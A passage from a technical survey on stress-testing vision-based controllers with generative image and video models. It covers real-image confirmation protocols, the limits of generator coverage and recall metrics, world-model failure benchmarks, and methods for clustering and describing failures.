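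The most promising filter checks the video against the robot's commands. Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, trained one network both to generate video from a robot's actions and to work out the actions from a video. After each piece of generated video, the program recovers the actions it shows and computes

mismatch = average of ‖commanded action − recovered action‖

If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the run stops. This catches one form of lost label, in which the arm in the video no longer follows the controller's commands. Tseng and colleagues warn that the mismatch is not a calibrated error probability, because the network that recovers actions from video was trained only on real video. The check might also stop a run because a failing controller moves unusually, which would discard a true failure.

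### Matched real and generated runs

Tseng and colleagues also provide the best model for comparing generated runs with real ones. They tested seven versions of π0.5 on clearing a table and collected three runs from each starting position:

- a run on the real robot
- a video generated from the actions the real robot had taken
- a closed-loop run in which the controller reacted to the generated video

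People scored every run without knowing where it came from.

The two generated runs help identify the cause of a mismatch. If the video is wrong when it follows the real robot's recorded actions, the error comes from the world model. If that video is right but the closed-loop run is wrong, the controller is probably responding differently to generated frames, as it would if it were reacting to a generator trace. On the task used for training, success rates in the generated runs correlated with the real ones at 0.96 for the recorded actions and 0.98 in closed loop. On a reversed version of the task, absent from the training data, the correlation stayed at 0.96 for the recorded actions but fell to 0.87 in closed loop.

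*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a small model car and a tracking system to compare real and simulated images from the same position. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), changing the rendered viewpoints had little effect on the driving model's internal map of its surroundings but made its planning clearly worse. This suggests that unfamiliar situations caused more of the decline than rendering flaws did.

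Matched runs should include successes as well as failures, because generated video can also hide a failure. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the world models used for comparison often showed a robot completing a grasp that had failed in the reference simulation. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that world models can agree with the reference on outcomes without reproducing how a controller fails, so similar success rates do not show that the failures match.

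### Looking for the nearest real image

Testers can also check a failure against existing real images, without new runs. Katz and colleagues searched for the latent code that best reproduces a given real image. A tester can do the reverse by starting with a generated image that causes a failure, finding the most similar real images taken from about the same position, and running the controller on those. If the controller makes the same large error on them, the failure is not an artifact of the generator.

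If the controller does not fail on the real image nearest to the generated one, the result is harder to interpret. Pixel distance tends to pick images with similar overall brightness, so the match may lack the glare or skid mark that caused the error. The tester could instead compare the controller's internal vectors, but traces left by the generator might put the failing image far from every real one. With either measure, the nearest recording may not be very similar, since testers use generators largely to reach conditions that nobody has recorded.

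When no real photograph closely matches the generated image, a tester can paste the suspected cause from the generated image into a real photograph. For example, Chakraborty and Bansal confirmed the painted strip as a cause by covering it, and a tester could also paste a generated strip into a real photograph. If the controller then makes the same error, and an equally large patch of plain asphalt from the same generator has no effect, the strip is the likely cause.

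### A protocol for settling a case

Suppose that in a search over generated images, the taxiing aircraft leaves the runway under a range of conditions, such as low sun across the centreline. The following test would show how many of these failures also happen on real images.

1. Before looking at any pictures, the tester writes down what counts as a failure. A program then draws 20 of the found failures at random, together with 20 generated runs in which the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting states.
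2. People look at frames from all 40 runs, mixed with real photographs, without knowing which is which. They reject any that they do not accept as a runway. The share of real photographs they reject shows how strict they are.
3. Someone marks the runway's edges in the remaining frames, and a program calculates the position and heading that each one shows. The tester repeats the simulation using only the controller's error relative to the picture. If the aircraft now stays on the runway, the failure came from a lost label.
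4. The tester finds the code that best copies each of a set of real images and compares the controller's estimates on the originals and the copies. If copying alone shifts the estimate by several metres, a generator trace could explain the failure.
5. A pilot taxis the aircraft in each condition, at several distances from the centreline, while the network estimates its position but does not steer. The tester puts these real errors into the equations of motion and checks whether the simulated aircraft leaves the runway.
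6. If it is safe, the network then steers ten real runs in each condition, with the pilot ready to take over.

The pilot should test the conditions from the 20 harmless runs in the same way. If the aircraft fails in 12 of the 20 conditions the search reported and in one of the other 20, the search has found real weaknesses. If it fails about equally often in both groups, the controller may be unreliable, but the search has not shown where.

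A few clean runs are weak evidence that a failure found on generated images does not happen on real ones. With 95% confidence, ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26%, and ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 clean runs. Ten 30-second runs in each of 40 conditions would take under three and a half hours of taxiing, though waiting for the right weather could take months. If the tester cannot find or stage a condition, the failure remains unconfirmed, and the engineers have to decide whether to fix it anyway.

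## What generators leave out and which failures that hides

A search over latent codes can only test images that the generator can produce. If it finds no failures, the controller may still fail in conditions that the generator cannot produce, and searching longer will not reveal those failures.

### How little an empty search proves

Let c be the generator's coverage, counted here as the share of real runs whose images it can reproduce closely enough for the controller to react in the same way. Let f be the controller's failure rate in those runs. The search says nothing about the remaining runs, and the controller might fail in every one of them, so

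true failure rate ≤ c × f + (1 − c)

Even if f is proved to be 0, the failure rate could be as high as 1 − c. With c = 99%, that is one run in 100. At an airport with 100 taxi runs a day, aircraft could then run off the runway 365 times a year.

More testing on the same generator can't bring the bound on the overall failure rate below the share of service conditions the generator leaves out. Suppose a generator covers 99% of service conditions and shows each of those as often as it occurs in service. After 300 random runs without a failure, the failure rate on covered conditions is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If every omitted condition is counted as a failure, the bound on the overall rate is just under 2%. After 30,000 runs without a failure, that bound is still 1.01%. An engineer who wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 needs coverage of at least 99.99%, however long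 the search runs.

The bound assumes the worst about the missing 1%, which is often reasonable because real blind spots are seldom scattered at random. Fog can last all morning, so a generator that cannot produce fog misses every image of every run that morning. The controller then has no good images from which to recover, and every aircraft that taxis in the fog has the same problem. If the missing images were scattered at random, about a quarter of 30-image taxi runs would contain at least one, but usually only one or two. The bound would then be too pessimistic, because the aircraft recovers from a wrong estimate on a single image.

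Clustering also makes the blind spot hard to notice in a trial. If fog occurs on 1% of days, a trial on 100 randomly chosen days has a 37% chance of including no fog, and a trial over one dry summer has an even higher chance. For the same reason, covering 99% of images can be much worse than it sounds if the missing images all come from the same few runs.

### Where blind spots come from

Mode collapse is the best-known cause, and it reduced one of the runway generators described earlier to a single kind of view. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) gives two explanations for why GANs drop part of their data. First, a discriminator of limited size cannot always detect that something is missing. Second, GAN training behaves like minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that averages over the generator's images, not the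 real ones.

Suppose 99% of the training images show clear weather and 1% show fog, and the generator produces only clear weather. The reverse divergence is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so there is almost no penalty for leaving out the fog. The forward divergence, which averages over the real images, is infinite. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the forward divergence, so it penalises omissions much more heavily.

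*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) disputes that the training objective is the main cause of mode drop. In its experiments, GAN generators trained without randomness dropped almost nothing, but they did so by memorising the training images. Removing the randomness is therefore little help to a tester who wants images that nobody has recorded.

Diffusion models also leave things out, even though they train on every image in turn. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) compared generated and real images using the Vendi score, which roughly counts the distinct kinds of image in a set. A set of 1,000 images scores 1 if they are all identical and 1,000 if they are all completely dissimilar. The generated images consistently scored lower than the real ones on collections of objects, faces and everyday scenes.

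Generators leave out some conditions partly because their training data is finite. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 images has a 37% chance of being absent from a random collection of 10,000. Farnia and colleagues trained a GAN called StyleGAN-XL on 1,000,000, 500,000 and 100,000 images, and its output was less varied with smaller training sets. The same happened with a diffusion model trained on 70,000, 35,000 and 17,500 faces.

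A large image collection may still contain only a small sample of weather. If 10,000 runway images come from 20 mornings, they sample the weather only 20 times, and a condition that occurs on 1% of mornings has an 82% chance of being absent from the collection.

A small latent code can leave things out even when the training data is complete. With the aircraft's state fixed, a code of two numbers can vary the image in only two independent ways. On a real runway, the sun's height, the clouds, the wetness of the asphalt and the skid marks can all change separately, so the generator has to tie some of them together or ignore them. Short codes make exhaustive testing possible, but they also make the tests more likely to miss conditions that occur in reality.

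Strong text guidance narrows the range of a diffusion model's images in a different way. At each denoising step, the program estimates the noise once with the caption and once without, then exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without caption + w × (estimate with caption − estimate without)

A larger guidance weight w makes the image match the caption more clearly but usually reduces variety. With the caption "runway in fog", strong guidance may produce only thick white fog and leave out the thin ground mist that hides the far end of the centreline. Farnia and colleagues mention a method, CADS, that adds noise to the caption's vectors during generation to recover some of this variety.

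GANs have a similar setting, called truncation, which pulls latent codes towards their average. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) measured its effect on a face generator. Strong truncation gave high-quality faces with much the same pose, colours and background. The share of real faces the generator could reproduce fell as truncation increased, reaching zero at full truncation. A tester who tightens guidance or truncation to remove flawed images should therefore remeasure coverage.

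### Measuring coverage in feature space

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compare images by their features, the numbers that a trained image classifier computes for each picture. They take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and draw a sphere around each one, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. Then they calculate

precision = share of generated images inside at least one real image's sphere

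recall = share of real images inside at least one generated image's sphere

Low precision means many images look unrealistic, and low recall means the generator leaves out much of the real variety. The more common Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) combines the two in a single number, which can hide low recall. BigGAN, which generates images of many kinds of object, had a good FID for lemons and broccoli but very low recall. Images of lemons and broccoli vary so little that missing most of the variation hardly changes the FID.

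Feature-space recall can overlook differences in a scene's layout, which matter more for steering than for judging pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose features that place less emphasis on the exact arrangement of a scene because almost no two images match exactly, but a controller steers by that arrangement. A real runway image can count as covered because the generator drew a similar runway with the centreline 2 m further left. A tester should therefore compare real and generated images only when they come from about the same state.

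Recall can also be far too high. Suppose 100 real photographs of fog lie close together in feature space. One generated picture in the middle may fall within the neighbourhoods of all 100, and a common variant of recall then counts all of them as covered. *CADMA* (2026) avoids this by pairing images one to one, so each generated picture can cover only one photograph.

*CADMA* tested the measures by splitting real photographs of ten kinds of object into two sets and treating one set as generated. It gradually replaced nine of the ten kinds in that set with more of the tenth, so the correct coverage fell from 100% to 10%. Ordinary recall was off by 25 percentage points on average, and the CADMA measure by 4. In images from StyleGAN-XL, *CADMA* also found that old-style aircraft and roosters were among the things missing, and that there were too many red cars.

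A single generated fog image is still more useful to an optimiser than CADMA's score suggests, because the search can start from its latent code and look nearby for worse fog. But one image does not show that the generator can produce the other 99 kinds of fog.

None of these scores can safely serve as c in the bound. *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) ran simple checks with known answers on the existing measures, and every measure failed many of them. It concluded that "no metric is suitable for absolute evaluations". *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) tries to answer that criticism with a measure whose score falls in proportion to the coverage lost. In the ten-object test, that measure had an error of 5 points, close to CADMA's.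 An error of 4 or 5 points is small enough to choose between two generators but too large to tell 99% coverage from 96%.

### Counting duplicates and missing objects

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, use duplicates in batches of generated images to estimate how many different images a generator can make. Duplicates become likely once a sample reaches about the square root of the number of possibilities, which is why two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. If a batch of s generated images has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the generator makes roughly s² different images.

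A program picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch of generated images, and a person decides whether any are duplicates. With a standard GAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, duplicates appeared in batches of about 400. This implies that the GAN can produce around 160,000 different faces, fewer than in the training set. With a design called ALI, duplicates appeared in batches of 1,000, which implies about a million faces. With another GAN, they appeared in batches of only 50 for pictures of cars or frogs, but 500 for aeroplanes.

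The test also supports the idea that small discriminators cause omissions, since the number of different faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. But the test can understate variety, because a generator that makes one picture 10% of the time will produce duplicates quickly even if the rest of its output is varied. Blurry VAE images are also hard to judge, and the count does not show which images are missing.

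A tester can find what a generator leaves out by counting objects in its images. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a segmentation network to label every pixel of 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images with one of 336 classes. A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. Newer GANs did better on bedrooms. The summed difference from real bedrooms was 428 for the weakest of three GANs and 23 for StyleGAN, which still drew too few people, doors and wardrobes.

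The generator drew plausible scenes without the missing objects, rather than smearing or distorting them. This is the worst outcome for a safety test, because nothing in the images shows that anything is missing. A person checking generated street scenes for realism would accept an empty pavement, and the controller would drive past it correctly, but the test would contain no pedestrians.

An optimiser can find codes that random draws almost never produce, so statistics on random samples can't show whether a search could reach a missing object. A more direct test is to search for the code that best reproduces a real photograph, as Katz and colleagues did for their runway images. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) ran this test on 50,000 training images, and an ordinary GAN reproduced most of them poorly.

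A poor match may only mean that the search for a code got stuck. Bau and colleagues therefore discard the generator's early layers and search over the input to the later ones. The later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and more, so if they cannot produce a particular person, the whole generator cannot either. This search can also get stuck, but the smaller problem is much easier to solve. The method recovered nearly perfect copies of images that the GAN had generated, so its failures on real photographs probably reflect real omissions.

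### The covering assumption

Ma and colleagues state formally what a generator must cover for a proof about its images to apply to the real camera. For a state s and surrounding conditions ω, let h(s, ω) be the true image and g(s, z) the generated one. They assume that

the maximum over s and ω of the minimum over z of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

The guarantee requires that, for every state and condition, some latent code generates an image within ε of the true one. A verifier can then add a margin of ε around each generated image to get a set that contains every image the camera could record. The states it computes as reachable from this set include every state the real system can reach.

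Ma and colleagues combine this with random sampling of starting states. If the verifier proves a share v of N random starts safe, then with probability 1 − δ, the share of all starts that are safe in every condition is at least

v − √(log(2/δ) / 2N)

They use 2,000 starts and δ = 0.05, which gives a correction of 0.03. If the verifier proved all 2,000 starts safe, at least 97% of starts would be safe whatever the weather. But the guarantee depends on the covering assumption, which a single uncovered foggy morning would violate.

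To check the assumption, Ma and colleagues took test images from four systems, including the taxiing aircraft and a drone, and searched for the code that best reproduced each image. The average squared error fell rapidly as they increased the code size from 2 to 64 numbers. They note that the true errors may be smaller, because a gradient search can miss the best code.

However, the assumption is about the worst image, not the average. Suppose the generator reproduces 990 of 1,000 test images with a squared error of 0.001 per pixel, and the other ten, which show fog, with an error of 0.1. The average error is about 0.002, which looks excellent even though the generator leaves out the fog entirely.

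The average squared error does limit how many images can be far off, because no more than 1% of them can have an error over 100 times the average. In taxiing, pixel shifts of 0.028, a squared error of about 0.0008, were enough to drive an early version of the controller off the runway. To guarantee from the average alone that at most 1% of images exceed this error, the average would have to be below 0.000008, which is a typical pixel error of under 0.3% of the brightness range. It would be much easier to report the 99th percentile and the largest error directly.

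Even the largest error would describe only the test images, so this check, like the recall measure for the taxiing generator, cannot show that the generator lacks a condition nobody recorded. Choosing a large ε would not fix this either, because the verifier would then have to allow for pixel noise strong enough to make the controller fail, and the proof would fail.

### When a world model misses the failure itself

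Even when the opening image is perfect, a video world model may be unable to generate some of the events that could follow. The base version of Vista, for example, could not show two cars colliding. *WorldFailBench* measures this kind of omission for robots. It runs the same controller from the same starting image in a world model and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real robot, and compares how the controller fails in each.

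The tests use two simulators, RoboTwin for two-armed robots and LIBERO for a single arm, and a real G1 humanoid that sweeps up rubbish and collects clothes. On RoboTwin, five controllers each attempted 20 tasks 50 times, for 5,000 reference runs. Two experts labelled the type and stage of every failure, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also ran the simulators a second time to show how much the results vary by chance.

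The comparison covers how often planning and execution failures occur. A planning failure means the robot chose the wrong object or order of steps, and an execution failure means it tried the right step but did it badly, for example by dropping a cup. The comparison also covers whether the controllers that fail most often at a given stage, such as grasping or placing, do so in the world model too, and whether success in the world model falls when someone moves, turns or resizes an object.

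| Environment | Error in failure-type frequency (percentage points) | Agreement on failure stage (correlation) | Correctly identified the harder of two scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, seven world models | 15.9 to 33.5 | −0.12 to 0.10 | 26% to 76% |
| RoboTwin, simulator run again | 6.1 | 0.90 | 95% to 100% |
| LIBERO, six world models | 27.1 to 38.1 | −0.27 to 0.23 | 0% to 18% |
| LIBERO, simulator run again | 4.5 | 0.68 | 85% to 95% |
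| G1 robot, six world models | 9.2 to 23.6 | −0.25 to 0.48 | not tested |

The stage results are the strongest evidence against using a world model for debugging. On RoboTwin, agreement is close to zero for all seven models, including DW05, which best predicted which controllers succeed more often. In one task, a controller had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, it failed to grasp the small block in 66% of runs and failed to place a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer relying on DreamDojo would have worked on placing, although grasping failed far more often in the simulator.

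For the scene changes on RoboTwin, the researchers picked 60 pairs of nearby conditions between which a controller's success rate had differed by at least 30 percentage points in the simulator. They measured each difference again with fresh runs and compared it with the predictions of seven world models. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model understated the change. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20° cut a controller's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a fall of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement.

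The figure of 400 out of 420 exaggerates the problem somewhat. All seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs, so the comparisons are not independent. The researchers also chose pairs with large changes, which are easy to understate and hard to overstate because no model could predict more than a fall from 100% to 0%. The last column of the table does not have this problem. Even the best model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in only 59% to 76% of cases, whereas rerunning the simulator did so almost every time.

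World models can also make the controller look worse than it is. On LIBERO, several predicted failure nearly everywhere. When the researchers turned a book from 40° to 50°, the success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles. This hides the failure boundary just as overestimating success does, because a search cannot locate the boundary from scores that are equally bad everywhere. The errors in failure type were smaller on the real robot, but that test covered only two tasks and had no repeat run for comparison.

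The researchers had fine-tuned all the models on expert demonstrations, which would normally show few failures. This might explain why the models reproduce failures badly, though the benchmark did not test that explanation. The benchmark also did not search the models' noise for failures, so a method like StressDream might still find some that are missing from ordinary generated runs. The results therefore show what a tester misses by sampling, but only suggest what a search would miss.

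### Searching for the world model's own errors

A tester can also search for situations in which the world model's own predictions are wrong. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called BasinLens, which searches over starting positions and opening actions that the real environment allows, not over latent codes. For each one, it compares the world model's prediction with what the simulator does next.

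BasinLens uses Bayesian optimisation to propose distant situations to try. It also takes the worst situations found and changes one feature at a time, such as the position of an object. In the main test, a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block to a goal, and each search had 64 trials and 12,016 possible starts to choose from. BasinLens found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of searches, compared with 40.6% for Bayesian optimisation alone and 10.9% for random trials. The gap between BasinLens and Bayesian optimisation alone could be due to chance. In simpler settings, such as choosing the opening actions in Atari games, random trials or Bayesian optimisation alone did at least as well as BasinLens.

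A search tends to select starts whose errors were high by chance, so Shi and colleagues retested them on new random seeds. The selected starts had an average error of 1.31, only modestly above the 1.19 of the default start. Neighbouring starts gave stronger evidence that the errors were not flukes. Starts one small step away from the worst ones had an average error of 1.25, about twice that of starts near randomly chosen ones. The model therefore predicts badly across whole regions, and a controller test that enters one will give unreliable results.

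In a second task, an agent moved between two rooms. Changing only its starting position raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. Shi and colleagues read the position from the model's internal vector, but the error of that readout rose only from 1.1 to 1.7 pixels, too little to explain the increase. In a third task, another world model sometimes failed to predict that the agent would pass through an opening in a wall. A planner using that model could reject a route that works.

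A tester could run such a search first and mark the regions in which the world model is unreliable. Any controller failures found in those regions would need checking in the simulator, and finding none would be weak evidence that none exist. The method needs a trusted environment for comparison, so it cannot find a blind spot that the simulator shares. Shi and colleagues also note that a valid situation may be rare, so their search does not estimate c.

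### Several generators, targeted data and real-image audits

Using several generators helps only if they miss different conditions. Two generators that each miss 1% of conditions independently will both miss only 0.01%. But if both were trained on the same fog-free data, both will miss fog, and adding a third trained on that data will not help. Arora and Zhang found that a mixture of three GANs trained together produced duplicates at about the same batch size as a single GAN, which suggests that the mixture was about as diverse as one GAN.

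In WorldFailBench, Ctrl-World identified the harder scene in 76% of cases when an object's size changed but in only 36% when its orientation changed. GE-Sim did so in 42% and 59%, respectively. A tester with both models could use each where it is stronger. But all seven models tested tended to understate the changes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a change is harmless. Two generators trained on different data are probably more useful than five trained on the same data.

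When the tester knows what is missing, training the generator on targeted data is a more direct fix. For example, fine-tuning Vista on recordings of crashes let it generate collisions. A small amount of new data can be enough if the generator was already trained on similar scenes. Ma and colleagues adapted a generator from simulated roads to a miniature city with 400 hand-labelled photographs. But someone must first notice the gap and then collect the data, which may mean waiting for fog or staging an accident.

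Another option is to make an existing generator's output more varied. Farnia and colleagues raised the Vendi score of a set of BigGAN images from 886 to 947 by giving unusual ones more weight. This makes a random sample more representative, but it adds no new images, so any conditions missing from the set are still missing. They also steered a diffusion model towards images unlike those it had already made. This can bring out rare conditions that the model has learned, but it cannot be relied on to supply fog if the training data had none.

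Checking the generator against real images can reveal gaps that nobody thought of. The tester records a random sample of ordinary runs and applies the copying check from the taxiing protocol to every image. If the controller's position estimates for an image and the generator's closest copy of it differ by more than, say, 1 m, the generator does not cover that image for this controller. This avoids arbitrarily choosing a pixel distance or feature space, and it measures coverage in metres of error, which the tester can put into the equations of motion.

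The number of separate occasions recorded matters more than the number of images. If the generator reproduces the runs from 300 randomly chosen days without a miss, a tester can be 95% confident that it covers at least 99% of days. Thousands of extra images from the same days would not improve that figure. Showing 99.99% coverage this way would take about 30,000 days, or 82 years at one airport. Audits can therefore find common blind spots, but they cannot support claims about very rare failures unless many airports or vehicles share their recordings.

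The photographs that the generator cannot reproduce lie outside the area that the search covered. The tester can run the controller on them directly to see whether its estimates are wrong there too.

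## Grouping failures and describing them in words

A search might return a thousand latent codes that send the taxiing aircraft off the runway, but the codes alone don't show whether they reflect one problem or many. To fix the controller, an engineer needs to know what conditions cause the failures, such as "low sun across the centreline".

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car's object detector that misses stop signs in snow. A company that knows this can collect photographs in snowy regions or delay the launch there. If the description is wrong and snow makes no difference, the company wastes that effort and may make the detector worse elsewhere.

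Getting from codes to a condition usually takes five steps:

1. Collect failures from many separate starts, so that they are diverse.
2. Choose the numbers by which to compare them, such as the latent codes, the features that an image network computes, or the controller's own features.
3. Cluster the failures.
4. Describe what the members of each cluster have in common.
5. Test the description on new images.

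### From failing runs to clusters

The size of a cluster depends on the search as well as on the controller. If 900 of the 1,000 codes show a wet runway, the optimiser may have found one weakness and kept searching near it.

In closed loop, the tester also has to decide which moment of the run to compare. Just before the aircraft leaves the runway, the camera sees much the same view whatever led it there. *Zetta ζ* (2026), which describes a system for improving robot controllers, therefore groups failed runs by the first moment at which they depart from successful ones:

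t = the first step at which distance(state, matching state in successful runs) > ε

The system then diagnoses only the run nearest the centre of each group. Reviewers can apply the same rule by hand, as they did in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025). They labelled each failed trial by its earliest causal error, so a bad grasp followed by a drifting arm counted as a bad grasp. For an aircraft that drifts slowly off course, the chosen moment depends heavily on ε.

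HDBSCAN, a common clustering program, finds dense regions and leaves out isolated points, so the tester doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. *CAFD* (2026) applies it to features from the image classifier VGG-16 and treats each cluster as one fault in the tested network. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) checked that assumption by retraining networks on one cluster at a time. For three clusters on each of four datasets, retraining fixed 56% to 99% of the errors in the chosen cluster and 12% to 42% of those in other clusters. Most clusters therefore seem to be distinct faults, although the 42% figure suggests that some share a cause.

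### Why distance between codes can mislead

Clustering by latent code assumes that nearby codes give similar images. The one-number generator described earlier draws a runway of brightness z². The codes 0.1 and 0.2 give brightnesses of 0.01 and 0.04, while 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.64 and 0.81. Both pairs of codes are 0.1 apart, but the second pair of images differs almost six times as much in brightness. *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) explains that training encourages such distortion because the model has to fit unevenly spread data into a space without holes.

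Entanglement makes failures harder to group. In an entangled latent space, changing one entry of the code alters several properties of the image, so a single step might lower the sun, wet the asphalt and shift the clouds. Two codes that both produce a low sun can lie far apart because their images differ in other ways.

Distances can also change when an engineer retrains the generator. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, start from the fact that many arrangements of the codes give the same images. If A is a smooth, reversible rearrangement, there is a second generator with

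G₂(A(z)) = G(z)

Once the prior is rearranged to match, the two generators produce the same images equally often, so the data are no basis for choosing between them. Syrota and colleagues trained a model twice on the same biological data and got similar clusters, but the clusters were arranged differently relative to one another. A tester should therefore be wary of concluding that two failure clusters are related just because they are neighbours.

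Their remedy is to measure distance through the generator. The program follows a path from one code to another in small steps and adds up how much the image changes:

distance = the minimum over paths of the sum of ‖G(next code) − G(code)‖

This gives the same answer for G and G₂. *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) had already argued that such distances would improve clustering. However, they measure changes in pixels, and a painted strip that fools the controller changes few pixels. A tester could instead add up changes in the controller's features.

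Clustering the raw noise of a large diffusion model is close to hopeless. Two random codes of 16,384 numbers are almost always about 181 apart, give or take 1 or 2, whether or not their images both show a low sun. The tester has to cluster the images or their features instead.

Clustering failures by the features of a network trained to predict errors can work well. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) trained a network to predict where a robot's depth estimates would be wrong, then clustered its internal features. The main sources of error it found were glare and dark edges at the foot of walls. Clustering by the controller's own features can hide the cause of a failure. If the controller mistakes a painted strip for the centreline, its features may resemble those for a real centreline in the same place, so the cluster would reflect the mistake but not the strip that caused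 it.

### Recovering a planted fault

Nobody knows all the faults of a real network, so researchers plant one and check whether it appears as a cluster. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) did this with a classifier of German traffic signs in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. Their conditional VAE has a 16-number code and receives the type of sign separately, so the code mainly captures properties such as brightness, blur and size. The search starts from a random code and takes 20 gradient steps, changing each number by at most 0.5. This raised the classifier's error rate on generated images from 8% to 76%. HDBSCAN then clustered the codes of the images on which the classifier did badly.

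To plant the fault, Speth and colleagues gave wrong labels to training images with bright surroundings, about 10% of the total. They also computed a reference code for the fault by averaging the codes of generated images with bright surroundings. They measured the distance between two codes as the largest difference in any single entry. For the "No Passing" sign, the search on the original classifier produced three clusters, all more than 1.09 from the reference. On the faulty classifier, it produced a cluster of 385 images 0.41 from the reference, whose centre decoded to a sign with bright surroundings.

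The fault was recovered, but the test was easy. Speth and colleagues chose brightness partly because the VAE already captured it, so the test did not cover a fault that the VAE fails to capture. On CIFAR-100, a more varied set of photographs, the VAE's images were too blurred to use. The reference code is also available only to someone who already knows the fault.

An engineer judging from the images alone would need to know how common bright surroundings are in general. In a version with a more widespread fault, about 1,000 of 2,000 random images of the sign met the brightness criterion, and the search raised this to about 1,200. The fact that 60% of difficult images have bright surroundings means little without knowing that half of all images do.

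If the decoder draws the wrong sign throughout a region of latent codes, the images no longer match their labels, and these mismatches can also form a cluster that looks like a fault in the classifier.

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) uses a harder test that mixes several planted problems in unequal numbers, in one case with 72 examples of one problem and only 8 of another. A rare but dangerous condition would form a similarly small group.

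### Grouping failures by where they happen

Chakraborty and Bansal found the painted strip without using a latent space. They took their images from simulators (X-Plane for the aircraft and a photorealistic model of Stanford office buildings for an indoor robot) and grouped failures by the vehicle's state.

For the aircraft, they laid out a grid of about a million states, with 101 positions across the runway, 101 along it and 101 headings. They rendered one image for each state and recorded how the controller would steer. Reachability analysis then works backwards from the runway's edge. In simplified form, it computes

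V(state) = the smaller of l(state) and V(next state)

where l is 10 − |p|, as before, so V is the safety margin of the run that starts in that state. The analysis took 6.5 hours, against an estimated 67.5 days for simulating a run from every state.

The result is a map of failing states in metres and degrees. Chakraborty and Bansal compared it with a map for an aircraft whose network makes no errors, to separate the failures due to vision from those that no estimate could prevent. Many of the failures due to vision lay near the runway's edges, where an aircraft pointing outwards sees little of the runway. More were on the right, because the camera is on the right wing and sees less of the runway from that side. An unusually large failing region 110 m along the runway led them to the strip.

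They then examined the images by hand. They covered the strip, and also pasted its daytime appearance into a night image at different strengths. The error in the estimated position shrank as the strip got darker. This graded response is better evidence of a cause than a single comparison with and without the strip.

The indoor robot's network uses a camera image to pick the next point to drive to. The robot clipped table corners and chair legs, tried to drive through gaps narrower than itself, and drove into one particular wall and a glass door. When Chakraborty and Bansal recoloured the wall to match another, the network again picked a sensible point on the floor. They suggest that the robot hit the door because the network detected the floor through the glass, which is plausible, but no matched comparison supports it.

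A map like this covers one set of conditions, so a new time of day needs a new map. The indoor map has five dimensions and took 6.5 days to produce. Chakraborty and Bansal left automatic clustering to future work, as Chakraborty and colleagues later did with explaining failures in words in the follow-up paper.

### Captions and prompts

For image classifiers, programs could already write such explanations. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used the text-to-image model Imagen to draw objects of a given class and kept the images that a classifier got wrong. A captioning model described them, and Imagen drew new images from each caption. A caption counted as a finding only if

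P(failure | class and caption) > P(failure | class)

The comparison uses new images, so a caption that fits only the original failures doesn't pass. The table shows how often the classifier gave a particular wrong answer with and without the caption.

| Caption | Wrong answer | Imagen | DALL·E 2, 30 images each | Real photographs, 30 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly on a flower | Bee | 0.0014% → 0.72% | 0 → 9 | 0 → 2 |
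| Crayfish in a net | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% → 1.73% | 0 → 4 | 0 → 4 |

The results from DALL·E 2, a different image model, make it unlikely that Imagen's quirks caused the errors. The real photographs are weaker evidence. If the flower made no difference, both bee errors would still fall among the flower photographs about one time in four. The corresponding chance for the net is about one in 18.

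Captions can also miss the main cause. The program found that a green background made the classifier more likely to label Persian cats as snow leopards. A caption that put the cat in snow raised the rate five times further, but the program had not proposed that caption. In another case, the caption mentioned a crayfish's colour and antennae but left out what had caused the classifier to label the image a fence.

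*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* starts from written descriptions instead. For minivans, it tested 1,230 of the 18,720 combinations of viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, chosen so that every possible trio of values appeared. One classifier mistook a small orange minivan, seen from behind in a snowy forest, for a snowplough in 300 of 1,000 images. Changing only one of these properties did not mislead it.

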